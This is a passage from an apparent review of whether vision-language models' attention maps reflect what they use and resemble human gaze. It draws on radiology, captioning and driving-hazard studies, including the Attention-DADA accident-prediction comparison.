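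One radiology model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. The image had almost no effect on its answers, so there was little effect for its attention to match.

On a second X-ray collection, the MedGemma correlations were about +0.06, so the safest reading is that attention and effect are nearly unrelated. Covering one small patch also tests only whether the model needs that patch. An enlarged heart spans many patches, so each can seem unimportant while its neighbours remain visible.

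Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists, which are annotations, not gaze data. No vision-language model had more than 22% of its map inside the outlines. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, used as controls, beat shuffled maps on every measure, but one had only 20.9% of its map inside the outlines, slightly less than the best MedGemma version at 21.4%. The overlap figures therefore separate good maps from bad ones less clearly than the paper suggests.

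Some attention weights do control what a model says, and the evidence comes from the same Qwen3-VL-8B. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, asked it about each panel of six-panel comic strips and scored every head by

G = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

where Aₖₖ is the attention on panel k when the question is about panel k. They took the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, forced them to attend to one panel, and asked about the strip as a whole. The answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Forcing 100 random heads did not redirect the answer, and forcing all of them produced nonsense.

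Averaging over many heads, as in the X-ray study, can hide a small group of heads that matters. But the comic strip findings may not extend to safety judgments, because selecting which panel to describe is simpler than deciding whether its contents are dangerous.

A model can also depend on attention even when the shape of its attention doesn't predict whether its answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026), masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Yet across 3,090 items, the correlation between attention concentration and correctness was 0.001. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a classifier trained on eleven features of the attention map predicted correctness with only 52% to 55% accuracy. A deeper probe of one architecture did better, with an AUC of 0.725, so the maps contain some signal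 that simple summaries miss. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models whose deeper layers attend to the right evidence even when the answer is wrong.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a model with a component for finding visual evidence. Masking the regions this component attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions cut it to 77.7%. The benchmark's questions are about small details in large photographs, where one region often holds all the evidence, so a faithful attention map is easier to obtain there than for a busy street scene.

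These experiments test whether an attention map shows which parts of the input a model used. The results range from almost no relation between the two to a strong one, so a researcher has to test the particular model, map and task rather than assume that attention maps are faithful in general. None of the experiments compared a model's attention with human gaze or its answers with human answers.

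### A close match from nearly uniform maps

Christian and colleagues built four captioning models from two encoders and two decoders to find out which part of a model makes its attention resemble people's. The encoder turns the image into 196 patch descriptions. It was either a convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring pixels, or a vision transformer (ViT), which compares all patches with one another. The decoder was either an LSTM or a Transformer. Of the 49 students, 22 described the scene and 27 said what a person in it was attending to.

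The decoder had the largest effect on how closely attention maps matched human gaze, accounting for 43% of the variation in similarity, compared with 9% for the encoder. LSTM decoders matched gaze better than Transformer decoders with both encoders and in both tasks. The Transformer decoders were also larger, so the difference may not be due to the attention mechanism alone.

The better-matching maps were almost flat. To measure spread, Christian and colleagues computed the entropy of each map, scaled so that 1 means equal attention everywhere:

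H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 196

The effective number of patches that receive attention is then 196 to the power H. People's maps covered about 18 patches in the task about other people's attention and 26 in the description task. The Transformer models covered 91 to 148, and the LSTM models covered about 195 of the 196. Averaging over the words of a caption cannot explain the models' broad coverage, because a model that attended to one patch per word would cover at most ten patches in a ten-word caption.

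A flat map can score well because the main measure was a rank correlation. Weights that range only from 0.0050 to 0.0052 get the same score as a sharply peaked map with the same order. The LSTM advantage also held on five other measures, so ranking is only part of the explanation.

The LSTM models' maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the average human maps, so the LSTM maps changed less than people's gaze did when the instruction changed. The Transformer maps correlated at about 0.35, so they changed more than people's gaze did.

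Much of the similarity between the attention maps and human gaze came from the middle of the picture. The centre map in the table is the average gaze on the other 199 photographs, so it contains no information about the photograph being compared. The "centre removed" columns show how much similarity remains when that map is held constant, again as a percentage of the similarity between different people's gaze. The raw figures differ by up to about one percentage point from those given earlier.

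| Map | Other people's attention | Centre removed | Description | Centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| CNN with Transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| ViT with Transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Centre map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Edges in the image | 67% | 53% | 80% | 66% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
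| Molmo, an open 7-billion-parameter model | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |

In the description task, the centre map beat all four trained models. With the centre removed, a plain edge map still beat them. All four models stayed above zero, so they carried some information specific to each photograph. In the other task, a map marking every person in the picture came within 2% of the ceiling, even though such a map doesn't show what anyone is looking at.

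The ceiling, which is the correlation r between two people's maps, is low, at 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other. If each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, r is the share of variance that comes from the pattern, and a model that reproduced the pattern perfectly would correlate with each person's map at √r. For r = 0.27, this is 0.52, nearly twice the ceiling. On this assumption, the best model's correlation of 0.24 is 89% of the ceiling but only 46% of what a perfect model of the shared pattern could reach.

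Selecting the best-matching head does not explain the LSTM models' lead, because selection favoured the Transformers, which had 32 maps to choose from while the LSTM models had one. Cross-validation showed that selection inflated the scores by no more than 0.003. Unlike Gandikota and Bau, however, Christian and colleagues did not test whether the model's output depended on the heads they chose.

Brain recordings gave a different ranking. When Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict the brain activity of eight other people viewing photographs, the choice of encoder affected the results, but the choice of decoder had no overall effect. Whether a model's attention counts as "human-like" therefore depends on which human measurement it is compared with. The models and the students both produced descriptions, but the study compared only where they attended, not whether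 they described the same thing.

### A model predicting other people's gaze

In Wang and Vallejo's study of 33 scenes and ten viewers, the correlation between GPT-4o's map and human gaze averaged 0.515 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across images. The four best matches were scenes in which the conspicuous, possibly risky elements were in one well-defined place. Wang and Vallejo suggest that the model has picked up the human tendency to prioritize threats. However, a conspicuous object in one place would attract gaze and high weights whether or not it was dangerous. Separating the effect of danger from that of conspicuousness requires pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, which Wang and Vallejo propose for future work.

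Wang and Vallejo's blurring also raises the score. They used a standard deviation of 60 pixels for the model's points and 30 for the human gaze. In the captioning study, blurring raised every model's similarity by 4 to 14 percentage points of the ceiling. Wang and Vallejo did not calculate how well their ten viewers matched one another, so their score of 0.515 can't be compared with a ceiling.

More importantly, neither the students nor the model assessed risk, so the correlation cannot show that they agree about it. A model could accurately predict where people look and still classify a dangerous scene as safe.

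### Whose gaze serves as the reference

Drivers use their gaze partly to control the car, which people watching a recording don't have to do. In *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) collected gaze from people watching recordings for BDD-A, a widely used set of 1,232 dashcam clips around braking events. Their 45 participants, each with more than a year of driving experience, imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever a student driver would need a warning.

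Xia and colleagues compared laboratory gaze with in-car gaze by showing laboratory viewers 200 clips from DR(eye)VE, an older collection that included the driver's gaze. The laboratory maps highlighted more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Online participants then judged which map was closer to where a good driver would look, and they chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials. Part of the difference arises because a laboratory map combines the gaze of several viewers, while an in-car map records one driver, who can look at only one thing at a time. Because participants judged where a good driver would look, their preference does not show that laboratory maps are a better record of where drivers actually look.

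The human gaze used as a reference also depends on driving experience. Kotseruba (2024), in *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze Allocation*, notes that the skills for observing traffic take several months to several years to develop after driving school. A model that closely matches novices' gaze may therefore also overlook what they overlook.

Instructions can greatly change where people look in the same footage. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, had people watch three driving videos with no extra task, while pressing a key when the speed crossed 100 km/h, and while reporting vehicles in the next lane. The dashboard took 13% to 15% of viewing time without a task and 37% to 43% in the speed task. In the vehicle task, the windscreen's share stayed within four percentage points of its level without a task. An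 unchanged model map would therefore become less similar to human gaze in the speed task but stay about as similar in the vehicle task. A comparison of hazard verdicts should use gaze from people who were judging hazards.

### Faults in driving gaze datasets

Most driving is uneventful, so drivers mostly look at the road ahead. Xia and colleagues report that models trained on DR(eye)VE tend to simply detect the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon. Such a model scores well on average but misses a pedestrian who steps into the road. To counter this, they measured how far the gaze on each frame differed from the clip's average gaze map, and trained more often on the frames that differed most. A similarity score averaged over all frames has the same weakness as the training data, because uneventful frames dominate both.

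Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, point out that existing datasets cannot show where a driver would have looked if they had turned left instead of right at the same place. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024) labels the manoeuvres and junctions in four large public datasets, DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, MAAD and LBW, and traces shortcomings of gaze-prediction models to limitations in these data.

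Kotseruba's dissertation found that driving straight and standing still dominate the four datasets. Gaze data is often noisy, missing or inaccurate at junctions, where errors do the most harm. Some recordings of the driver and the road are not synchronised, and software misplaces some gaze points when transferring them from the driver's view to the road camera's. After she corrected the DR(eye)VE maps, existing models scored better with no change to their design. A model that also received the driver's manoeuvre and the road context improved on the best previous results by more than 80% overall and by 30% in the hardest situations.

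Accurate gaze data can still be a poor standard for a model's attention. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives an example from DADA-2000, a collection of 2,000 accident videos. The viewer fixates on the vehicle that caused the first collision and overlooks motorcycles and pedestrians who could be part of a second one. A model that attended to the motorcycles would score lower on similarity to the viewer's gaze, even though the motorcycles were a real danger.

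Few viewers per clip make the reference noisy as well. If two viewers correlate at r, the average maps of two separate groups of k viewers should correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

BDD-A has at least four viewers per clip. If drivers' attention maps correlated with one another at 0.27, as the students' did on photographs, maps from two groups of four drivers would correlate at 0.60, and maps from two groups of 25 at 0.90. A score of 0.55 would therefore be close to the limit for a dataset with four viewers per clip, but well below it for one with 25.

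### What a similarity score must pass

A similarity score should fall when a researcher compares the model's map for one clip with people's gaze on another. Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for the same clip and 0.40 for a different one. Only 0.05 of the correlation depends on what the clip shows, and the rest comes from habits such as looking down the road. Edge maps and outlines of all road users are also useful baselines, since they can match gaze without any assessment of danger.

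The verdict should also depend on the regions that give the map its score. If the model and the drivers both attend to the van, a researcher can remove the van from one copy of the clip and, from another, a parked car of similar size that drew little attention. The probability of "accident" should fall further in the copy without the van. Because the cyclist may keep the probability high, the researcher also has to remove the van and cyclist together, or show each alone. The researcher should choose the head, layer and method using other clips, so that the map isn't selected for its resemblance to human attention on the test clips.

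The human map has to come from people who answered the same question about the same footage as the model, and include enough of them to estimate how well one group's attention predicts another's. Researchers also need these viewers' verdicts, because a map that passes every check still does not show whether the model agreed with them.

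## Whether looking at a hazard is enough for people

If two drivers who look at the same things do not tend to agree, there is little reason to expect a model that looks where drivers look to agree with them. The evidence is mostly indirect. Most studies record where each person looked and whether that person found the hazard, so they measure accuracy. They seldom test whether people with similar gaze make similar judgements. Their results still limit how strong the link between gaze and agreement can be, because two drivers who look at the same motorcycle will disagree if only one of them notices it.

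### Looking without noticing

Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, describe "looked but failed to see" errors, in which people fail to notice a clearly visible item. These errors occur in driving, in reading medical images and in laboratory search tasks. In eye-tracking studies, researchers record such an error when a person fixates on an item but does not report it.

Wee and colleagues tested how distraction affects these errors. Twenty licensed drivers watched 320 dashcam videos, each two to eight seconds long, and reported where the hazard was. In one condition this was their only task, and in another they also had to monitor something away from the road. Distraction lowered their accuracy whether or not they looked at the hazard. They had looked at about a third of the hazards they missed while distracted.

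When their attention was divided, the same people therefore detected fewer of the hazards they looked at. A gaze map that records only whether the eye landed on the hazard would not show this difference. However, distracted drivers may have looked later or more briefly, so the result does not prove that identical gaze led to different outcomes.

In a second experiment, eight drivers received a visual alert whenever they looked away from the road for too long. The alert rarely appeared when the limit was 1.5 seconds, but appeared often when it was one second. Wee and colleagues think the one-second alert may reduce both kinds of error, though eight drivers are too few to settle this.

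Estimates of how often drivers look at a hazard but still respond incorrectly seem to conflict. In *Where and when do drivers look when searching for road hazards?*, a study of 30 drivers, participants had looked at the hazard on 40% of the trials they got wrong. Song and Wolfe (2024) had earlier tested eight drivers on 262 near-collision videos and called such errors relatively rare in *Did you look at the moose?*. Part of the conflict may come from whether the errors are counted as a share of incorrect trials or of all trials. If drivers get 20% of trials wrong and have looked at the hazard on 40% of those, the error occurs on 8% of all trials.

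*The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* suggests that drivers may also fail to report a motorcycle because they saw it but forgot it before they answered. The study examined 16 occasions on which drivers at junctions did not report an approaching motorcycle. On 11 of them, the driver had fixated on it for at least 60 milliseconds. These drivers looked at the unreported motorcycle about as often and for as long as at one they did report, although a comparison of 11 people could easily miss a modest difference.

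People also miss changes to things they are looking at. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* compared drivers who had lost part of their visual field with drivers who had normal vision. Those with field loss fixated on a pedestrian about 97.7% of the time and those with normal vision 100%, yet both groups missed some changes, even in intact parts of the visual field. The changes represented a potential hazard but were not dangerous in themselves, so drivers may have had little reason to notice them.

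### Noticing without looking

Drivers can also react to hazards they never look at directly. In *Out of the corner of the driver's eye* (2016), Huestegge and Böckler reanalysed the eye movements of 40 drivers who viewed 89 traffic photographs for two seconds each and pressed a key if they thought the scene called for braking or slowing down. Three driving instructors had sorted the photographs by how strongly they called for braking. The drivers fixated on 96.2% of the serious hazards they responded to, but on only 40.3% of the medium ones.

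Huestegge and Böckler suggest that this happened because medium hazards took longer to judge, and drivers under time pressure skipped the final look. Medium hazards do not seem to be easier to see in peripheral vision, which begins about five degrees from the point of gaze. Drivers made longer eye movements to reach serious hazards, 6.9 degrees on average against 5.5 for medium ones, so they must have picked up some sign of danger from further away.

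A second experiment varied how far the hazard was from the point of gaze. Forty-two new participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a traffic photograph for 250 milliseconds, and pressed a key if they would brake. The hazard appeared either at the centre or 5.5 or 7 degrees away from it. Participants responded to 86.7% of the serious hazards, 58.2% of the medium ones and 11.9% of the scenes with low braking demand. Distance from the centre had no significant effect on these rates, though responses to medium hazards were about 50 milliseconds slower in the periphery.

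Participants therefore looked at a different position relative to the hazard, but their judgments did not detectably change. With only 12 photographs of serious hazards and 12 of medium ones, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants said whether they would brake, and their answers were compared with the instructors' categories, so the response rates reflect agreement with instructors more than accuracy about what happened next.

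Results for moving scenes are similar. *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues, 2020) studied how quickly drivers perceive a critical hazard. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 49 people took part, and those aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and 388 milliseconds to choose how to avoid it. Huestegge and Böckler cite an estimate of 175 to 200 milliseconds for locating a target and starting to move the eyes towards it, so a driver has time for about one eye movement in 220 milliseconds.

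*Peripheral and central vision in hazard localization with a gaze-contingent scotoma paradigm* tested central and peripheral vision separately. The experiment either hid the centre of the visual field with a grey disc that followed the viewer's gaze, or hid everything except a circle around the point of gaze. It adjusted the size of the hidden area to find how much of the visual field viewers could lose and still detect 80% of hazards. Either kind of vision was enough on its own, but viewers needed a larger visible area when the centre was hidden.

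Even when peripheral vision is enough to perceive a hazard, it is not as good as central vision. In *Watch out for the hazard!*, researchers blurred either the centre or the periphery of driving clips and found that central vision mattered more for perceiving hazards. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes experiments in which drivers who had to rely on peripheral vision were slow to respond when the car ahead braked suddenly. It also explains that some road users are easy to miss in peripheral vision because objects that are close together are hard to tell apart there. A motorcycle, for example, is small enough to blend into the signposts, trees and road markings around it.

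Brief glances have similar limits. Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that people who glance at traffic scenes miss pedestrians and cyclists, especially in crowded scenes. Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues (2017), in *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*, found that drivers begin to understand a road scene within 100 milliseconds, but the researchers do not consider such a short glance enough for safe driving.

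Peripheral vision also makes a low similarity score hard to interpret. Suppose a driver keeps looking down the road but notices a van pulling out to the left, while a model's map is highest on the van. The driver's gaze map and the model's map differ, even though the driver and the model both based their judgments on the van.

### Experienced and novice drivers

In the data that Huestegge and Böckler reanalysed, 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers were equally likely to press a key in response to a hazard, but the experienced drivers pressed it sooner. Both groups took about equally long to fixate on the hazard. The experienced drivers were faster between that first fixation and the key press, which suggests that experience helped them judge the hazard faster rather than find it sooner.

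*Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* describes the same pattern in earlier video studies. Many found that young novices and experienced drivers did not differ significantly in how soon they saw a hazard, while others found that novices took longer to respond after seeing it. Drivers also respond faster to hazards they rate as riskier. A novice may therefore see a pedestrian at the kerb as soon as an experienced driver does but take longer to treat the pedestrian as a danger.

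The time between fixation and response includes more than recognition. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026), in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization*, point out that reaction times combine perception, decision and movement. An experienced driver may respond sooner because they recognise the danger earlier, need less evidence, or press the key faster. Huestegge and Böckler add that processing begins in peripheral vision before the first fixation, so the first fixation is only a rough boundary between finding a hazard and judging it.

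Novices do not always look in the right places, however. *Visual Sampling Behavior Does not Explain Risk Perception* (Lorenz, Hilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pradhan and colleagues in which inexperienced drivers were less likely to fixate on potential hazards. Whether novices look in the right places may depend on the kind of hazard. In a photograph of a child already on the road, novices and experienced drivers can both see what they need to look at. If a parked lorry might be hiding a child, a driver has to know to watch the space behind it, so the two groups' gaze should differ more.

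### Missed findings in radiology

Radiologists also look at abnormalities and fail to report them. Harold Kundel and colleagues, who studied how radiologists search chest X-rays, divided missed abnormalities into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at it too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer but decides that it is normal or not worth reporting.

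Gaze data identify search errors fairly directly, although a radiologist may see something in peripheral vision without looking straight at it. Recognition errors and decision errors are harder to tell apart, because researchers must infer the type from how long the radiologist looked, and a long look could mean either a decision error or difficulty recognising the object. Two radiologists could also study the same small shadow for two seconds and produce matching gaze maps, even though one reports a nodule and the other takes it for a blood vessel.

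The best-known demonstration that people can look at something without noticing it is by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, a familiar task, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. According to the wiki article *Inattentional blindness*, the gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, yet 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

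The radiologists were searching for nodules and had no reason to expect a gorilla, so the rate at which they missed it is weak evidence of how often they miss nodules. They were usually wrong but still tended to agree. If 20 of the 24 missed the gorilla, two radiologists picked at random would have given the same answer 71% of the time, mostly because both had missed it.

### How much looking helps

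Looking at a hazard makes noticing it more likely. In *Where and when do drivers look when searching for road hazards?*, drivers were more likely to look directly at the hazards they located correctly than at those they missed, and drivers who looked earlier responded earlier. However, at any given moment, at most 70% of the drivers were looking at a hazard they went on to locate.

Looking at a hazard can greatly improve drivers' chances of finding it even if many of those who miss it also looked at it. Suppose 100 drivers watch a clip and 80 find the hazard. Of those 80, 64 looked at it, as did 8 of the 20 who missed it. Then 40% of the drivers who missed the hazard had fixated on it, as in the study. But 89% of the drivers who looked at the hazard found it (64 of 72), compared with 57% of those who did not look (16 of 28).

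The effect on agreement is smaller. Pick two of these drivers at random and treat their answers as independent once it is known who looked. They agree if both find the hazard or both miss it:

- if both looked, 0.89² + 0.11² = 80%
- if only one looked, 0.89 × 0.57 + 0.11 × 0.43 = 56%
- if neither looked, 0.57² + 0.43² = 51%

Pairs with matching gaze, where either both people looked at the hazard or neither did, agree 76% of the time, compared with 56% for pairs with different gaze. The 32-point difference in detection shrinks to a 21-point difference in agreement. Pairs in which neither person looked count as matching, but they agree only about as often as expected by chance.

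The link appears weaker in real driving. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at busy urban junctions in a car that tracked their gaze and the surrounding traffic. About a minute after each turn, the drivers looked through a set of pictures that included decoys and picked out the road users they had encountered. One of the researchers had labelled each road user as relevant or irrelevant to the turn. The percentages below come from the study's counts. A road user counts as "looked at" if the driver's gaze came within two degrees of them horizontally.

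| Road users | Recognised, if looked at | Recognised, if not looked at |
|---|---|---|
| All | 124 of 355 (35%) | 83 of 351 (24%) |
| Relevant to the turn | 103 of 257 (40%) | 33 of 96 (34%) |
| Irrelevant to the turn | 21 of 98 (21%) | 50 of 255 (20%) |

Looking at a road user seems to raise a driver's chance of recognising it by 11 percentage points overall, but by only about 6 points for relevant road users and 2 for irrelevant ones. Much of the overall difference arises because drivers looked at relevant road users more often and also remembered them better. A statistical model using eight measures of gaze predicted recognition correctly 72.8% of the time, while always predicting "not recognised" was right 70.7% of the time.

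This probably understates how much looking helps drivers notice things, because the test measures memory as well as perception. The drivers recognised only 29% of the real road users but drove safely, so they must have noticed some that they could not identify a minute later.

Drivers can also look somewhere because of a judgement they have already begun to make. When drivers located the hazard correctly, they had begun looking at its future position two seconds before it appeared. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, people clicked where they expected a hazard, and their clicks correlated at 0.52 on average with where 30 other drivers had looked in the same videos. People who expect the same danger may therefore look at the same place, so similar gaze could reflect shared expectations even if looking did little to produce them.

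Lorenz and colleagues come closest to testing judgement itself. Their 27 participants watched eight 35-second clips of driving in Berlin in a virtual reality headset and turned a knob to rate the risk from 0 to 100. In one clip, a car illegally overtook on the right. Most people looked at it, and their ratings moved closer together. In a clip of driving through a one-lane construction zone, most people looked at the vehicle ahead, but their ratings stayed far apart.

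They then rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 100 and trained a machine learning model to predict the ratings of people who were not in its training data. The model's average error was 19.4 points when it used only the scene and the person's age and driving frequency, and 19.8 when it also used how long the person had looked at each type of object. Always predicting the average rating gave an error of 25.1.

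Knowing where people looked therefore did not improve the predictions. However, the gaze data were coarse. For example, they recorded how long someone looked at cars, but not whether they were looking at the overtaking car or a parked one. The test also did not check whether pairs of people with more similar gaze gave more similar ratings. Similar gaze may still go with similar ratings in scenes with one obvious danger, such as the illegal overtaking, but the test gives little reason to expect a strong link across ordinary traffic.

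## What driving studies find

In *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Karim and Qin compared the judgements of drivers and AI. They showed six licensed drivers 100 five-second dashcam videos, half of which contained a crash, and every driver watched the whole set twice. The researchers did not ask the drivers whether they expected a crash. They inferred this from the drivers' gaze, assuming that a driver could not have anticipated a crash before first fixating on one of the road users involved.

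That first fixation came 2.61 seconds before the crash on average. A neural network built to anticipate crashes warned 1.02 seconds earlier. Li and colleagues treat this as the network's minimum lead over drivers, because a driver may look at a car for some time before judging it dangerous.

The network's lead over the drivers is less certain than it appears, because drivers can notice danger in peripheral vision, as Huestegge and Böckler found, and so may anticipate a crash before they look at the car. The lead also depends on how high the network's estimated probability must be to count as a warning. A lower threshold produces earlier warnings but more false alarms. Li and colleagues assumed that the drivers gave no false alarms, but did not measure this. They also did not measure attention similarity or judgement agreement, and they left for later work whether the network gave weight to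 the same road users that drivers looked at.

### Predicting accidents from two-second clips

Ryu and Wallraven recorded the gaze and judgments of thirty drivers, all with at least a year's experience. They took 100 videos from DADA-2000, 50 with an accident and 50 without, and called the resulting dataset Attention-DADA. They cut each video into five overlapping clips, and for each of the 500 clips the drivers judged whether an accident was about to happen. The last clip of each video ends half a second before the collision (or, in videos without an accident, half a second before the end), so that an imminent impact does not make the answer obvious.

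Five vision-language models answered the same question: the commercial Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini, and InternVL-3, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen-2.5-VL, whose internals are open to researchers. All five date from 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Each model received the question in six wordings. The table gives the average macro F1 scores when the models had no guidance about where to attend.

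| End of clip, seconds before the event | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

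The drivers improved greatly as the event approached, mainly because they recognised more of the accidents. The models improved much less. Prompts and image editing that directed the models' attention helped slightly, but no model exceeded 0.67.

A coin would score 0.5, so the drivers seem to have done worse than guessing on the earliest clips. They probably did not. If h is the share of accident clips on which someone answers "accident", and f the share of normal clips on which they do, then with equal numbers of each

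macro F1 = h / (1 + h + f) + (1 − f) / (3 − h − f)

If drivers answered "accident" on 15% of the early accident clips and 8% of the early normal ones, they would be right on 53.5% of clips, slightly better than chance, but their macro F1 would be only 0.45. Rarely answering "accident" lowers macro F1, even when the clips show little sign of one yet. The commercial models' early lead over the drivers may therefore reflect a greater readiness to answer "accident" rather than better foresight. Someone who always answered "no accident" would score 0.33, and Qwen-2.5-VL scored only slightly higher.

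The models' answers also varied with the wording. For each model, Fleiss' kappa across the six wordings stayed below 0.3 in every period. If a model answers "accident" half the time, a kappa of 0.3 means two wordings produce the same verdict on 65% of clips. Averaged over the six wordings, the model could then match the drivers' majority verdict on at most 82% of clips, however good its attention was.

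Ryu and Wallraven do not report how often models and drivers agreed, but the possible range can be worked out from their scores. When a question has two possible answers, two observers with accuracies p and q must agree on at least p + q − 1 of the items and can agree on at most 1 − |p − q|. If F1 is taken as a rough stand-in for accuracy on the last clips, a typical driver (0.88) and the best model (0.62) agreed on between 50% and 74% of them, or 59% if their errors were independent. The drivers' kappa of 0.77 on the same clips corresponds to about 88% agreement between two drivers, if half of their answers were "accident". So even the best models probably agreed with the drivers on these clips less often than the drivers agreed with one another.

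### Attention similarity on right and wrong answers

Ryu and Wallraven focused their attention comparison on InternVL-3, the open model they rated best. The model's ranking of the seven areas of interest matched the drivers' rankings less closely than those rankings matched one another, and this gap stayed about the same in all five periods. Over the same periods, the drivers' lead over the model in F1 grew from 0.03 to 0.32. A growing difference in attention, at least as this ranking measures it, therefore cannot explain why that lead grew.

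However, the ranking is too coarse to show some important differences. When a driver looks from the car ahead to a van about to pull out, both looks count as attention to vehicles. A model that kept attending to the car ahead could have the same ranking as the driver and miss the van.

Ryu and Wallraven also present four videos as examples. In the two where the drivers' attention stayed stable, Kendall's tau between drivers and model ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. Similarity fell in the two where the drivers' attention shifted, for example towards an overpass or an overhead sign. They conclude that the model can reproduce human attention when it is predictable, but not when it shifts. They chose the videos for their high or low similarity, so the examples illustrate this pattern but don't test it. An overpass may also have nothing to do with an accident, in which case a model that ignored it would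 match the drivers less closely without missing any evidence.

To see whether attention similarity went with correct answers, they compared tau between the clips above and below the model's median accuracy. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. They ran six comparisons, testing accident and normal clips separately under three conditions: no guidance, guidance by prompt and guidance by image editing.

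Only one comparison showed a significant difference. On normal clips, with prompts guiding the model, tau averaged 0.481 for the 208 more accurate clips and 0.355 for the 42 less accurate ones (p < 0.01). If all seven kinds of region were in view, these averages mean the model put about 5.4 of the 21 pairs in the wrong order on the more accurate clips and 6.8 on the less accurate ones. No comparison on accident clips was significant.

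If six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%. At the 1% level the chance is 6%, so the reported p-value makes a fluke less likely but does not rule it out. A common correction for six tests requires p below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and a p-value reported as "below 0.01" may or may not meet that threshold.

The overlapping clips are not independent either, and the 42 less accurate ones could come from as few as nine videos. With m clips per video and a correlation of ρ between clips from the same video, n clips carry roughly as much information as

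n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 250 normal clips are worth about 83. If the clips from one video also tend to fall on the same side of the accuracy split, a p-value of 0.01 would become about 0.14 after allowing for this.

The same problem makes the five null results weak evidence against a link. If tau varies between clips with a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing two groups of 125 independent clips would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11. If the clips carry only a third as much information as independent ones, the difference would have to be about 0.18 for the same chance of detection, which is larger than the difference Ryu and Wallraven found.

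The significant result may come from the model's false alarms. A median split normally gives two groups of about 125 clips, but here the groups had 208 and 42. The model's accuracy was probably the same on most normal clips, perhaps because it answered "no accident" to every wording. The 42 clips would then be those where it gave at least one false alarm, and on these its attention was less like the drivers'. Attention that differs from drivers' is thus a plausible warning sign of false alarms in ordinary traffic, but this result doesn't cover missed accidents.

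The most important limit for this question is that the test measures accuracy instead of agreement with the drivers. The two are probably nearly the same on normal clips, because most drivers correctly answered "no accident". They differ on early accident clips. If 15% of drivers answer "accident", a model that correctly gives that answer agrees with 15% of them, while a model that wrongly answers "no accident" agrees with 85%. On the last accident clips most drivers are right, so a correct model agrees with most of them.

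If human-like attention led the model to the drivers' verdicts, it would make the model wrong on many early accident clips and right on many late ones. These effects could cancel in a test that covers all five periods. Attention similarity could therefore be linked to agreement with drivers even though it shows no link with accuracy on accident clips. Testing this requires comparing the model's verdict with the drivers' verdicts on each clip.

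### Stable gaze, rising agreement among drivers

Ryu and Wallraven's drivers were already looking at similar places six seconds before the event, but they did not agree on which clips were dangerous until much later. On accident clips, the correlation between drivers' gaze maps was 0.72, 0.75, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73 over the five periods. On normal clips it was 0.73 or 0.74 throughout. Over the same periods, Fleiss' kappa for the verdicts on all clips rose from 0.125 to 0.766.

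The gaze correlation on accident clips varied significantly between periods but did not rise steadily. The period explained only about 4% of the variation, and the clear change was between the third and fourth clips. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the reported statistics match an analysis that treats all 250 accident clips as independent.

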